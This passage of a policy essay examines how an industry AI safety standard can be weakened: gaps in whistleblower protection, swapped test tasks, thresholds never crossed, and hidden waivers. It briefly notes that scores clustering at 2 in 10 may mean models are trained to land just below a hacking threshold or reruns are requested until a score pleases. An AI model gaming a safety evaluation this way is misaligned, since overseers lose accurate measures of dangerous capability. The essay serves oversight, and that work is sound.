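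The programme is poorly suited to a safety ceiling. It covers only violations that affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property, according to the Justice Department (2025). The conspirators in the car case sent some of their documents by post, but AI developers would probably use email and chat. The programme also requires a criminal fine or other recovery of at least $1 million. Federal protection against retaliation likewise covers reports of criminal antitrust violations, but prosecutors might treat an agreement on safeguards as a civil matter. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of that law.

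Outsiders can check whether the parties have made it easier to report a side agreement. The standard could require each firm to tell its staff that no confidentiality agreement stops them from reporting one to the authorities. The tester's contract should say the same, because the tester sees all three firms' results and may notice a pattern before anyone else. A regulator can also compel testimony rather than wait for someone to come forward. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to do this with OpenAI, Anthropic and METR in its investigation of recent incidents with AI agents.

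### How a sound standard goes bad

A standard can pass all six checks when it is published and fail them two years later. An unannounced revision is easy to catch if it changes the published text. Announced revisions can also weaken a standard. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, dropped the pledge to pause.

A loosened standard is harder to notice when its text stays the same and only the test changes. If the tester replaces the hacking tasks with harder ones, fewer models will reach the published threshold of 3 successful runs in 10, so fewer will need safeguards. The tester can reveal this by running an old model on both sets of tasks. If the model succeeds in 30 per cent of runs on the old tasks and 10 per cent on the new ones, its chance of reaching the threshold has dropped from about 62 per cent to 7 per cent.

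Another bad sign is a threshold that no model ever crosses. It may be too high, although the models may simply be safe. The clearest evidence that it is too high would be a model that scored below the hacking threshold and then broke into real networks. Results that cluster at 2 in 10 are also suspicious, because firms may be training their models to score just below the threshold or asking for reruns until they get a score they like. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 62 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold, but only a 38 per cent chance if its developer may discard one bad score and rerun the test. The tester should therefore publish the number of reruns with every score.

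The parties may also start to grant one another waivers. If they publish who asked and who succeeded, an outsider can compare the founders with everyone else. Suppose the founders obtained 9 of the 12 waivers they asked for, and other developers 2 of 10. If membership made no difference, a gap at least this large in the founders' favour would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The founders might have had better grounds for asking, so the outsider would next need to read the reasons for each decision. Unpublished waivers are harder to find, but an outsider can sometimes detect them from release dates. If the tester needs three weeks with a model and A releases one five days after finishing its training, the tester can't have completed the test, and a customer can ask A who agreed to skip it.
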